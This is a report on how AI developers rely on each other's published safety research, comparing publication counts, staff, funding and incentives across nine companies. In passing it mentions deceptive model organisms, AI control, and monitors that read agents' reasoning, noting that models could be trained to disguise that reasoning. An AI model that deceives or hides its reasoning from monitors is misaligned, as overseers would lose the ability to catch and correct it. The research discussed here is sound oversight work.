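# How AI developers depend on each other's safety research, and what would make each of them lead

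## What safety research is and how one developer relies on another's

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the usual examples. These companies also research how to keep their models from causing large-scale harm, and they publish much of that research. A company can therefore make its models safer with methods that a competitor paid to develop. It can also decide not to work on the problem itself because others already are. Economists have terms for both situations, but people who write about AI use several of them loosely, so the definitions come first.

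### Research, practice and capability

Safety research is work that produces new knowledge or methods for preventing large-scale accidents or misuse of AI systems. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts the published work of three leading developers by approach. Its categories include mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate the numbers inside a model into concepts a person can follow, and robustness research, which improves a model's behaviour on unusual inputs. They also include safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and unlearning, which deliberately makes a model worse at some dangerous tasks. The paper leaves out research on correcting systems already in use, making models harder to steal, and strengthening society's defences, for instance in cybersecurity. The term safety research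 covers these subjects too, because they also bear on large-scale accidents and misuse.

Safety practice is what a company does to its own models and processes, whoever invented the method. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes most of it: testing a system during development, judging its likely social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon a system that fails. A company can do all of this without discovering anything new. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* include both practice and research. In practice, the company tests its models for deception and for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), while its research teams investigate risks that may arise later, such as models that carry out AI research on their own.

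A developer with no safety research group could test its models thoroughly using other people's methods, while one with a well-known group could still rush a product out. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), a study of insurance for AI companies, cites press reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release.

Capability research, which trains stronger models and looks for better ways to train them, is hard to separate from safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and paying customers, so that a chip given to one use is unavailable for the other two. But Gan concedes that an outsider would find it hard to tell the two kinds of research apart, and that legitimate safety research can advance capability.

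Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard example of safety research that also improves capabilities. People judge a model's answers, and training then makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. Researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique, as Delaney and colleagues note, and it does make a chatbot less likely to insult its users. It also makes the chatbot more likely to give a helpful reply, which is what customers pay for. A fix for hallucination, a model's tendency to present invented claims as fact, would likewise prevent accidents and give the company that found it a considerable commercial advantage. Some safety measures may also need advanced capabilities to work at all, as Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

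Some researchers have proposed a test for borderline cases. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) would count a method as a safety contribution if it improves safety relative to general capabilities, and asks researchers to measure the improvement. *Safetywashing* (2024) asks anyone who proposes a new safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions) to report how closely its scores track general capability. It also warns that readers tend to assume that whatever a safety team releases is safety research. The test is useful for judging whether a piece of work adds any safety that a stronger model would not have brought anyway. It is less useful for separating safety research from capabilities research, because much of the work that companies use, including RLHF, is best counted as both. When a safety technique also improves the product, a company has commercial reasons to develop it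 and to keep the details from competitors.

### Why published research is close to a public good

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop others from using. Blomquist and colleagues set out the four combinations of these conditions. An oil reserve meets neither. It is hard to stop people from fishing in the open ocean, but every catch leaves fewer fish. A satellite network can serve another user without leaving less for the rest, but its operator can refuse access; economists call this a club good. A stable climate is a public good because it meets both conditions.

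A published safety method is close to a pure public good, as the climate is. One company's use of it leaves no less for others, and any rival can read the paper once it is on the open web. Blomquist and colleagues class academic journals as club goods, presumably because of subscriptions, but machine learning researchers often post their papers on free preprint servers, which removes most of that barrier. Using the method still costs money, because a company needs chips to run it on and absorptive capacity, the in-house skill to understand and apply research done elsewhere.

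Unpublished research is a different kind of good. One more user would still take nothing from the others, but the company that did the work can keep it from everyone else as a trade secret. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons for keeping safety research private. A competitor might use the result to build a more capable product. People who want to misuse a model might learn how its safeguards work and how to beat them. Foreign governments might benefit. Some results stay private because nobody wants to spend weeks writing a paper. Even Anthropic, which publishes a lot, says that it shares only "some" of its findings on emerging risks. Safety research is therefore a public good only when companies choose to release it, although *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) calls it one without qualification.

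A spillover is the share of the benefit from one company's research that others receive without paying. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* argues that spillovers should be large in exploratory safety research, which opens a new line of work, because the developer pays the whole cost upfront and others can then use the result. The problem is smaller for minor refinements to established methods such as RLHF. The paper concludes that the industry probably does too little exploratory work. The reasoning is standard economics and seems sound, but the conclusion is inferred from how research generally works, and the paper does not measure spillovers in AI safety.

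A developer's safety research benefits the public as well as its competitors. Many harms from AI systems fall on people who neither built nor bought them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this as a reason why companies may invest too little in research that would reduce such harms. That reason would apply even if there were only one developer, so the resulting shortfall can easily be mistaken for the effect of companies free-riding on each other's research.

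### How one developer relies on another

Developers rely on each other's safety research most visibly through published methods. A developer reads how a competitor trained or tested a model and does the same, often with changes. RLHF spread this way and has gone through many versions since.

Developers can also rely on free testing tools. A company, a university or a government institute may release the software and test questions it uses to examine models, and other developers can run them instead of designing their own. A developer that relies entirely on such a test can miss dangers that its designers did not think of. Developers can also rely on each other for training data that makes models safer. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) expects them to leave the collecting of such data to each other, but says the size of this problem depends on how much customers care about safety, which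 it could not establish.

Staff hired from another developer bring knowledge that papers omit, such as which approaches failed, which settings matter, and how long a proper test takes. Hiring is the only way unpublished research can reach another developer, and confidentiality agreements limit what staff can share. The hiring company does pay for this knowledge, but the money goes to the employee rather than to the employer that funded the research.

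The last channel is the use of a competitor's risk assessment in place of one's own. Suppose a developer tests a model, finds that it gives little help to someone trying to build a weapon, and releases it. A second developer with a model of about the same strength may conclude that its own must be harmless too. Or it may argue that any danger its model poses already exists, because the competitor's model is on sale. Some safety policies allow this second argument through a marginal-risk clause, which lets a company judge its model's risk by comparison with models its competitors have already released. The other channels supply a method or a skill, but this one supplies a conclusion. A developer can test a borrowed method on its own model, while a borrowed conclusion may be false of that model because its training data and safeguards are different. If the first assessment was wrong, every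 developer that relied on it is also wrong.

### Using, specialising and free-riding

Suppose Company A publishes a good method for detecting when a model deceives its users, and competitors B, C and D adopt it without paying. Company B keeps its own deception team and improves the method. Company C moves its deception team to robustness, where less is known. Company D closes its team and spends the money on a faster product. B is building on A's work, as scientists ordinarily do. C is specialising, which may well make the companies' combined research more valuable by reducing duplicated work. Delaney and colleagues make the same case to outside funders, arguing that they might waste money by repeating what companies already do and would do better to fund different research.

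Only D is free-riding, which means contributing less than one otherwise would because others' contributions are free to use. Askell and colleagues use the term more broadly when they say that companies entering a market late can free-ride on the front-runner's research and development. Their usage would also cover B and C. The narrower sense, which requires a reduction in effort, is the useful one here because people who complain about free-riding are objecting to that reduction.

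It also leaves out a case that people often include. A fourth competitor, E, never meant to do safety research and would have done none even if the paper had never appeared. E benefits from the paper, but the paper has not reduced E's contribution, which was already zero. If E planned no research because it expected others to publish, however, it was free-riding from the start. Nobody could tell from E's output alone whether that was its reason.

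This makes free-riding hard to prove. A short list of publications is weak evidence, because the company may be doing the work and keeping it private. Citations of a competitor's papers show that a company uses them, but B would have plenty of those too. To separate C from D, one would need to know the company's total safety effort, in staff and computing power, over several years. If the total holds steady while the subjects change, the company is specialising. If the total falls soon after a competitor's results appear, it is reasonable to suspect free-riding, though a cash shortage or a new chief executive could cause the same fall. It would help to know whether the company cut back on the subjects where competitors had published and kept working on the others. The evidence would be stronger if a competitor stopped publishing on some subject and the company then started its own work on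 it, because the company's earlier inactivity probably did depend on the competitor's effort. Minutes of the meeting where managers made the decision would settle the matter faster, but outsiders do not see them.

### Producing knowledge and applying it

For producing safety knowledge, it matters little which company does the research, as long as someone does it well and publishes it. One good result can serve every developer, including those that contributed nothing.

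Applying safety research is different, because each developer has to apply a method to its own models at its own expense. Yet some of the harms would reach everyone. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that a catastrophe at any one lab destroys what all the labs have at stake. If three companies run independent risks of causing such a catastrophe, two at 1 percent and the third at 30 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 31 percent. Halving the risk at both careful companies lowers that total by less than one percentage point, while halving it at the careless one lowers the total to about 17 percent.

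In a weakest-link problem, the overall outcome depends on the least careful participant. Accidents fit this description only roughly, because every company's risk matters in the example, and if all three were equally careless there would be no single weak link to repair. Misuse fits better, because someone who wants help with an attack can try every model on the market and needs only one that provides it. Excellent safeguards at four companies therefore do little good if a fifth has a comparable model with poor safeguards.

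"AI safety is a public good" can therefore mean that safety knowledge is a public good or that a low risk of catastrophe is one. The industry could publish excellent safety methods and still be very dangerous because some developers do not use them. Better knowledge may also lead developers to advance capabilities faster, which would offset part of the safety gain. In Gan's calibrated scenario, whose inputs are assumptions and not estimates, labs that race each other lose between a quarter and a third of the safety gained from more productive research because they speed up their capability work. Gan also distinguishes publishing safety findings from enforcing a minimum of safety effort, and expects different effects from each.

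There are two questions about developers that depend on each other's safety research. One is how much of it they do in total, given that each can use the others' results. The other is who applies it.

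## How unevenly developers contribute, and how well it can be measured

The best way to compare developers' contributions to safety research would be by the staff and computing power each puts into it. Outsiders can see published papers much more easily, so most attempts to measure contributions count those. Four such counts have appeared since 2024. They cover different companies, define safety research differently, and disagree about which company contributes most.

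### Three companies, 2022 to 2024

Delaney and colleagues found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the three companies' websites by hand, and searched a preprint server for papers with safety-related terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They then assigned each paper to the approach it fitted best.

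Most of the papers are on either improving human feedback, which includes methods such as RLHF (31 papers, or 39 percent), or mechanistic interpretability (19 papers, or 24 percent). Another ten are on robustness and nine are on safety evaluations. Only one (1 percent) is on model organisms of misalignment, which are simple demonstrations of deception or other bad behaviour that researchers can use to test safety techniques. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is inclined to act against its developer's intentions.

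Most interpretability research came from Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues credit it with 12 of 17 papers, although they count 19 interpretability papers in total. The 17 may come from an earlier version of the study, which included only 61 papers across all subjects because of an error in their code. Anthropic's share is between 63 and 74 percent, depending on who wrote the other two papers.

Even the lower figure may be too high. In a comment on *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a forum post about the study, Arthur Conmy wrote that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers from the period. If Google DeepMind wrote five of the 19 papers and the count missed five more, Anthropic's 12 would be half of the true total of 24.

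The study cannot show how far ahead of the rest of the industry these companies were, because it left out every other developer. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that Meta, Microsoft and the parts of Google outside DeepMind would have met some of their criteria. The search by first author could also miss papers that company staff co-wrote with an academic lead author.

### Five companies and six universities

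*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) adds Meta and Microsoft, and compares the five companies with six American universities. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and, with the help of a language model, classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The universities produced 795 of these and the companies 383. Safety and reliability research made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'.

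Computer science papers often have dozens of authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among those institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half the paper and half its citations. Counted this way, total output in generative AI, including work unrelated to safety, was as follows:

| | Citations per paper | Papers | Citations |
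|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
| Six universities together | 22 | 3,578 | 78,858 |

For safety and reliability research alone, the ranking depends on whether one counts papers or citations. Google DeepMind published more papers than any of the universities, while the other companies did not stand out. Anthropic and OpenAI had the most citations, followed by Google DeepMind, and all three had far more than any university. Other researchers evidently use these companies' research heavily, although some of the citations may be due to the fame of the companies' products.

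Several features of the data affect the comparison between companies. The Google DeepMind row includes the rest of Google, which makes DeepMind look more productive than it is. Strauss and colleagues collected papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but not from Meta's, so they probably undercount Meta's papers. They also note that one of OpenAI's best-known papers, on training models to follow instructions with human feedback, seems to be missing from their data. Including its roughly 13,000 citations would raise OpenAI's total by more than 70 percent, so a single missing paper can change a ranking by citations.

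The definition is also much broader than the one Delaney and colleagues used. It includes work on bias, privacy and general reliability, much of which has little to do with large-scale accidents or misuse. Even under this broad definition, Strauss and colleagues found only about six company papers on persuasive, addictive or sycophantic behaviour by models (sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear) when they searched titles and abstracts for keywords. A developer looking for ways to deal with these problems will find few in its competitors' research.

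### Safety as a share of what companies publish

A raw count favours large organisations, so *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) looked at proportions. It gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. It used a Google language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else, then traced how each company's safety share changed over time.

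Anthropic's share fell steeply over the years, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from the 2023 era, and that people judging by current output alone might rank it level with OpenAI.

The data are too weak for that conclusion. One reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the analysis did not search. The missing posts included work on detecting lying by models and the results of a joint evaluation with OpenAI. If Anthropic moved its safety posts from the main site to the alignment blog, its measured share would fall even if its researchers were doing as much safety work as before. The author also acknowledged that the share might have fallen because Anthropic's product staff had begun to publish more.

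The figures for Google DeepMind have a different problem. The company does a great deal of scientific research unrelated to its chatbots, which it can publish freely. This lowers the safety share of its publications but doesn't show how it divides its effort on frontier models. The author also conceded that a paper in a publications index differs from a post on a company's front page.

Frontier developers, including all three companies, publish little of the research that makes their best models stronger, so outsiders cannot work out what fraction of their research on those models concerns safety. A company that stopped publishing capability research altogether would appear more devoted to safety. The share of publications is therefore a worse measure than the number of safety papers, which at least does not depend on how much other research a company chooses to publish.

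### Nine developers in 2026

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers the most companies. It is published about twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged those grades into an overall score for each company on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

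One indicator is a count of published research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from models acting against their developers' intentions. It excludes capability research, work on hallucinations, and the documents companies publish about individual models. The table gives the counts with the overall scores.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to May | Total | Overall score |
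|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 | 2.66 (C+) |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 | 2.01 (C) |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 | 2.28 (C) |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1.32 (D+) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.87 (D-) |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 (D-) |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 (F) |

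Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI account for 114 of the 127 publications, or 90 percent. Anthropic accounts for 36 percent of the total and 43 percent of those published since the start of 2025. Four of the nine companies have no publications in the count.

The order of the three leading companies, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, has changed from year to year. Google DeepMind had the most publications in 2023, the three were almost level in 2024, and Anthropic had more than twice as many as either of the others in 2025. The 2025 figures fit crowding out, in which a rise in one party's contribution causes a fall in another's, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published less as Anthropic published more. But each fell by only two or three papers, which a few delayed projects could explain. If the pace of early 2026 continued, Google DeepMind would finish the year with about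 17 publications, OpenAI with 12 and Anthropic with 19, so both declines would reverse while Anthropic stayed near its peak.

The count has its own weaknesses. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the forum post about the earlier study, compiled the list up to July 2025 for his website, AI Lab Watch. The institute's staff then extended it to the end of May 2026 and added entries for Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai. They may have defined safety research differently than he did, which would make 2025 and 2026 harder to compare with earlier years. In *IAPS*, Stein-Perlman calls counting papers crude because it doesn't measure their quality and can miss useful research that never becomes a paper.

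The totals depend heavily on the definition used. Strauss and colleagues found 383 company papers where the institute found 127, although their five companies included only four of the institute's nine and the periods overlap for little more than two years. All of these totals are small compared with the wider field's output. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of close to 4,000 papers, built by starting from about 350 known safety papers and following citations. The database underrepresents blog posts and its contents depend on the initial list, but it is large enough to show that most published safety papers come from outside the frontier developers, even though those companies dominate the industry's contribution.

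The overall scores cannot independently confirm the paper counts, because the experts had the counts when they graded and research was only a small part of what they assessed. They also considered subjects such as company structure, whistleblower protection and military uses of AI, and each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. Because most of the evidence is public, a secretive company can score badly even if its practices are good. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor implementation.

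### Support for outside researchers

Developers can also contribute by helping other people do safety research, which the index treats as a separate indicator. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship that provides funding and mentors. Its subjects include model organisms, on which Delaney and colleagues had found one company paper, and AI control, on which they had found none. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all supply mentors to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI also give researchers free use of their models, usually worth up to about $1,000.

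In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The index also lists a Google DeepMind research fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. Its source is an entry in a third-party directory, not a Google publication, so the figure needs confirmation. If it is right, Google DeepMind may spend more on outside safety researchers than its paper count suggests.

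The index lists no mentoring programme or dedicated safety grants at Meta, xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai. Meta gave outside evaluators early access to several versions of its Muse Spark model. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai release the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of many of their models, so researchers can download them and study how they work inside. DeepSeek also releases versions saved partway through training, which help researchers see how a behaviour develops.

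Interpretability research depends on deep access to models, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI give that access to their leading models only to selected partners or fund recipients. Open weights therefore help outsiders in a way that a count of publications doesn't measure. But releasing weights is not itself safety research, and a company may do it for purely commercial reasons. Measured by open weights, DeepSeek and Mistral contribute more than xAI, although all three score zero on publications.

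### Staff and budgets

The Future of Life Institute also asked the companies how many technical staff work mainly on safety research. Five of the nine returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Z.ai's team works on immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks, so much of its work may be safety practice rather than research.

OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, including ones for interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluations and the automation of alignment research. Anthropic and Meta also named their teams. None of these answers includes team sizes, and a company could split 40 people into eight teams or keep them in one. The index found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, but xAI did not return the survey, and the companies that did revealed little about their staff.

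The largest sum in the survey answers is the $25 billion that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has committed to curing disease and to what it calls AI resilience. In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within twelve months. AI resilience covers independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research, but OpenAI did not state in its answer how much will go to each, so the commitment cannot be compared with another company's safety budget. The foundation's spending is also separate from what the company spends on its own safety teams.

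Figures for the computing power used in safety research would be at least as useful as staff numbers, because a safety team without enough chips cannot run large experiments. Ideally, each developer would report both every year, using the same definition of safety research as its competitors. Outsiders could then tell whether a fall in publications reflected less work or more secrecy.

### What a paper count cannot show

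Counting papers gives a minor refinement the same weight as a method that every developer later adopts. Citation counts partly correct for this, but they are also higher for commercially useful work, such as RLHF. Citations also take time to accumulate, so they are little help in judging work from 2025 or 2026.

Unpublished work is a larger problem, because companies differ in how much they hold back and some subjects are more sensitive than others. Delaney and colleagues suspect that robustness research is especially likely to stay private. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports that safety researchers its author knows at Google DeepMind find it harder than before to get permission to publish. This evidence is second-hand, but if it is accurate, the fall in Google DeepMind's count between 2023 and 2025 may reflect its publication rules more than its research.

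A paper count may greatly understate how much safety research a company does. It is a better measure of what the company gives to others, since secret results seldom reach competitors. A company with a large private research programme may be careful with its own models while contributing almost nothing to the safety of anyone else's.

None of the counts adjusts for company size. A developer with 1,000 researchers that publishes 40 safety papers is making a smaller effort for its size than one with 200 researchers that publishes 20. Strauss and colleagues count more than fifteen times as many generative AI papers from Google, including DeepMind, as from Anthropic, yet Anthropic is slightly ahead in the index's count of safety publications. The two sources cover different years and use different definitions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that safety makes up a much larger share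 of Anthropic's published work than of Google's.

### Which ranking survives

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI rank differently depending on the measure. Google DeepMind leads in the number of safety and reliability papers that Strauss and colleagues counted, and Anthropic leads in the index's narrower count. OpenAI comes second in the overall scores and third in the index's publications. Anthropic is only six publications ahead of Google DeepMind in the index, so seven missed Google DeepMind papers would reverse their order, and Conmy's comment shows that omissions on that scale are plausible.

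The gap between these three companies and Meta is harder to attribute to measurement error. Even if the index missed half of Meta's safety papers, as Conmy reported the earlier study did with Google DeepMind's interpretability work, Meta's true total would be 18, still ten fewer than the number recorded for OpenAI. Meta also trails in support for outside researchers and in the overall score. Microsoft is harder to compare because only Strauss and colleagues included it, and their company-level figures mainly cover generative AI as a whole.

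Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai appear to rank below Meta, but the evidence on them is thinner. Only the index covers them, and four of the five did not answer its survey. Their low counts mean that outsiders have found very little published safety research from them. The counts do not show whether these companies would do more if Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published less.

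## Why some developers do more safety research than others

The counts do not explain why Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish so much more safety research than their competitors. The others may be free-riding, but they may also do little because the work would be unprofitable, they lack the staff, or their leaders think the risks are exaggerated. The right remedy depends on the cause. A subsidy might persuade a company that finds the research too expensive, but would probably do little to persuade one that thinks it pointless.

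### What makes a topic worth paying for

Delaney and colleagues describe three commercial incentives to do safety research. The first is reputation, since a company known for safety can more easily attract staff and customers, and a serious incident could drive both away. The second is regulation, because some research helps a company comply with current or expected rules. The third is usefulness, because some research also improves the product.

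All three incentives favour work on human feedback. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a chatbot more polite and more helpful. It also makes the chatbot less likely to give advice on committing crimes, and regulators may prohibit such advice. These benefits come mainly from methods that already work. Debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a human judges between them, might one day let people supervise models that know more than they do, but it needs years more research. Delaney and colleagues therefore expected companies to prefer refinements of RLHF.

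Companies have several reasons to avoid building model organisms of misalignment, which are models deliberately given flaws such as deceptiveness so that researchers can study them. The work may alarm people who don't realize its purpose is preventive. Its results may strengthen the case for new regulation. They may also show that the company knew how its products could be unsafe, which would make a finding of negligence more likely after an accident. And because the test models are simpler than the best commercial ones, the company learns little from them about improving its products.

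The incentives are mixed for most other topics. The table summarizes what Delaney and colleagues wrote about six of these topics and gives the number of company papers they found on each. Multi-agent safety concerns the risks that arise when AI systems interact.

| Topic | Papers | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 19 | Impresses recruits more than customers | Helps explain AI decisions where rules require it, but may hasten such rules | Indirect, since a well-understood model is easier to improve |
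| Robustness | 10 | Prevents erratic behaviour in public | Helps where rules demand high reliability, as with driverless cars | Allows higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Supports claims of safety, but a failed test does damage | Some governments require tests | May show how to get more out of a model |
| Honesty | 3 | Builds trust | Strict rules unlikely soon | High, since users get fewer false answers |
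| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Weak, since blame is hard to assign | Weak for the same reason | Grows as companies sell agents |
| AI control | 0 | Mostly among experts | No relevant rules known | Could allow the use of models that may be misaligned |

The incentives match the paper counts well for human feedback and model organisms, but less well for the topics in between. Honest models would be very valuable to customers, yet the companies had published only three papers on honesty, perhaps because they kept the best results to themselves. Interpretability had 19 papers even though its benefits are indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain that number better than any general incentive. They judged the incentives in the same study that counted the papers, so their judgments are not independent of the counts.

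Companies may prefer to design safety evaluations themselves so that they can influence what regulators later require. This incentive may not lead to good research, because an easy test suits them better than a hard one. Developers also face growing pressure to have some safety test. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes three bills in Congress that would create a new regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Such rules would make evaluation research more valuable to every American developer, including those that now publish none.

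Commercial incentives can also discourage a company from studying its own products. Strauss and colleagues argue that developers have reason to play down problems that appear after release, because the findings could put off customers or attract regulators. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or coding errors, although some of these problems had already led to lawsuits. But the share was only 6 percent at the universities, which had no products to protect. They may have lacked data, since only developers have full records of how people use their models and what goes wrong. The small difference between the two groups is therefore weak evidence that commercial motives explain the lack of research.

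### How the 2024 predictions turned out

Delaney and colleagues also used the incentives to predict what companies would work on next, which is a better test of their analysis. They expected little growth in model organisms, multi-agent safety, or safety by design, which seeks alternatives that would give stronger reasons to expect safety than today's training methods do. They expected somewhat more work on control, honesty, unlearning, and models' tendency to seek power. The Future of Life Institute does not divide its count of 2025 and 2026 publications by topic, so checking these predictions means looking at individual projects and at the subjects that companies teach new researchers.

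The prediction about control looks right. Mentors from all three leading companies now offer it in the MATS training programme. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on its approach to safety includes "control cases", which are arguments that the developer would catch a misaligned model's bad behaviour. OpenAI applies a related idea by having a strong model read the reasoning and actions of its internal coding agents and alert staff to anything suspicious. An outside group had earlier proposed something similar, with a weaker but trusted model checking a stronger model's code.

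Work on honesty has also grown, at least at OpenAI. In 2025 the company published research on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and urged developers not to train models in ways that would teach them to disguise that reasoning. It has since described how to train agents to report their own misbehaviour, and has released its tests of how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning. Delaney and colleagues had warned that companies might keep such work private because of its commercial value. OpenAI may have withheld some, but it has published a good deal that competitors can use.

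The prediction about model organisms is more doubtful. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that Anthropic, whose researchers pioneered the method, might continue regardless of the incentives. But by 2026, mentors from Google DeepMind and OpenAI were also offering it as a mentoring topic. A mentoring topic is weaker evidence than a company paper, and probably carries less risk of bad publicity. OpenAI has also taken that risk more directly. It deliberately trained gpt-oss, its open-weight model, to be better at dangerous biological and cyber tasks, and published a paper on the results. The experiment tested for dangerous skills rather than deception, so it was not a model organism of misalignment. It still required OpenAI to make a model more dangerous on purpose and publish the findings, which Delaney and colleagues thought would deter companies.

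As predicted, the index does not list multi-agent safety among the subjects of the companies' mentors. Google DeepMind's research fund does list "robust safety guarantees", which is close to safety by design, but this information comes from the same third-party directory as the fund's budget.

### Founders' aims and legal structure

The three incentives apply to Meta and xAI as well as to Anthropic, so they cannot by themselves explain why some companies publish dozens of papers and others none. One obvious difference is the founders' motives. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important reason for founding all three leading companies. They left values out of their analysis because it was unclear which topics those values would favour and companies might become more profit-driven as the stakes grew.

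Some founders also wrote their aims into their company's legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter includes a public purpose alongside profit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company, can choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, which is also a public benefit corporation. OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control in December 2024 but abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 under outside pressure.

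A developer's legal structure is a poor predictor of how much safety research it does. A charter can protect safety research that managers already want to do, but it does not require them to start any. Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary for-profit company and has more publications in the index than OpenAI. xAI was a benefit corporation from April 2023 until it gave up the status in May 2024, and the index lists no safety publications from it in either year.

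The founders' aims fit the pattern better, because the three companies that began with concern about large-scale risk publish the most safety research. But they also started before most of the others and trained leading models early, and three cases are too few to tell whether their motives or their head start explains the difference.

### Researchers, models and customers

Safety researchers tend to want colleagues who work on the same problems, which helps companies with strong teams recruit. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling models more capable than people. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, moved to Anthropic to continue similar research, which shows how an established group can gain from cuts elsewhere. Anthropic then published far more safety research in 2025 than in 2024, while OpenAI published less, though one researcher's move cannot explain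 that change. A developer starting a team has to recruit its first few members without the advantage of an established group.

Access to frontier models matters for some safety research. Delaney and colleagues expected AI systems to do more of the work in safety research, which would favour companies that can use their strongest models before release. But some interpretability research needs only smaller models, and universities can do it well. Access therefore helps explain why companies dominate certain topics, but it explains much less about the differences between frontier developers, since each has its own models to study.

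Business customers may also encourage safety research. A hospital or a bank has more reason to ask for assurance than someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday, because it has more to lose from a model's mistakes. But Strauss and colleagues found few papers on medical and financial uses, which suggests that such customers are not driving published research. Business customers are also most likely to ask about errors that affect their own operations, so their demands may make products reliable without leading to much research on large-scale accidents or misuse.

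A safety research team takes up a larger share of a small company's budget. If a useful team costs $20 million a year in salaries and computing, it would take 20 percent of the budget of a developer that spends $100 million a year, but 0.4 percent for one that spends $5 billion. The smaller developer would do better to read other companies' papers, provided it keeps enough in-house expertise to use them. This may partly explain the missing safety research at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai. It is a weak explanation for xAI, which was valued at roughly $250 billion when SpaceX took it over in February 2026.

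### Releasing the weights

A developer that releases its model's weights gives up some of the means of keeping it safe. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, add filters, or withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did in 2025 when an update made one of its models too flattering. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot take it back, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Research on monitoring and filters is therefore worth less to an open-weight developer, whose users can choose not to apply the results.

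Some safety research matters more when a developer releases its model's weights. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its safety testing of GPT-5.5 did not include training the model to excel at dangerous tasks, because the weights would stay private. It had done this with gpt-oss because anyone could retrain that model. Open-weight developers have similar reasons to study unlearning and safeguards that survive retraining. Open release should therefore change which safety topics a developer studies, but it doesn't explain why a developer would do no safety research at all.

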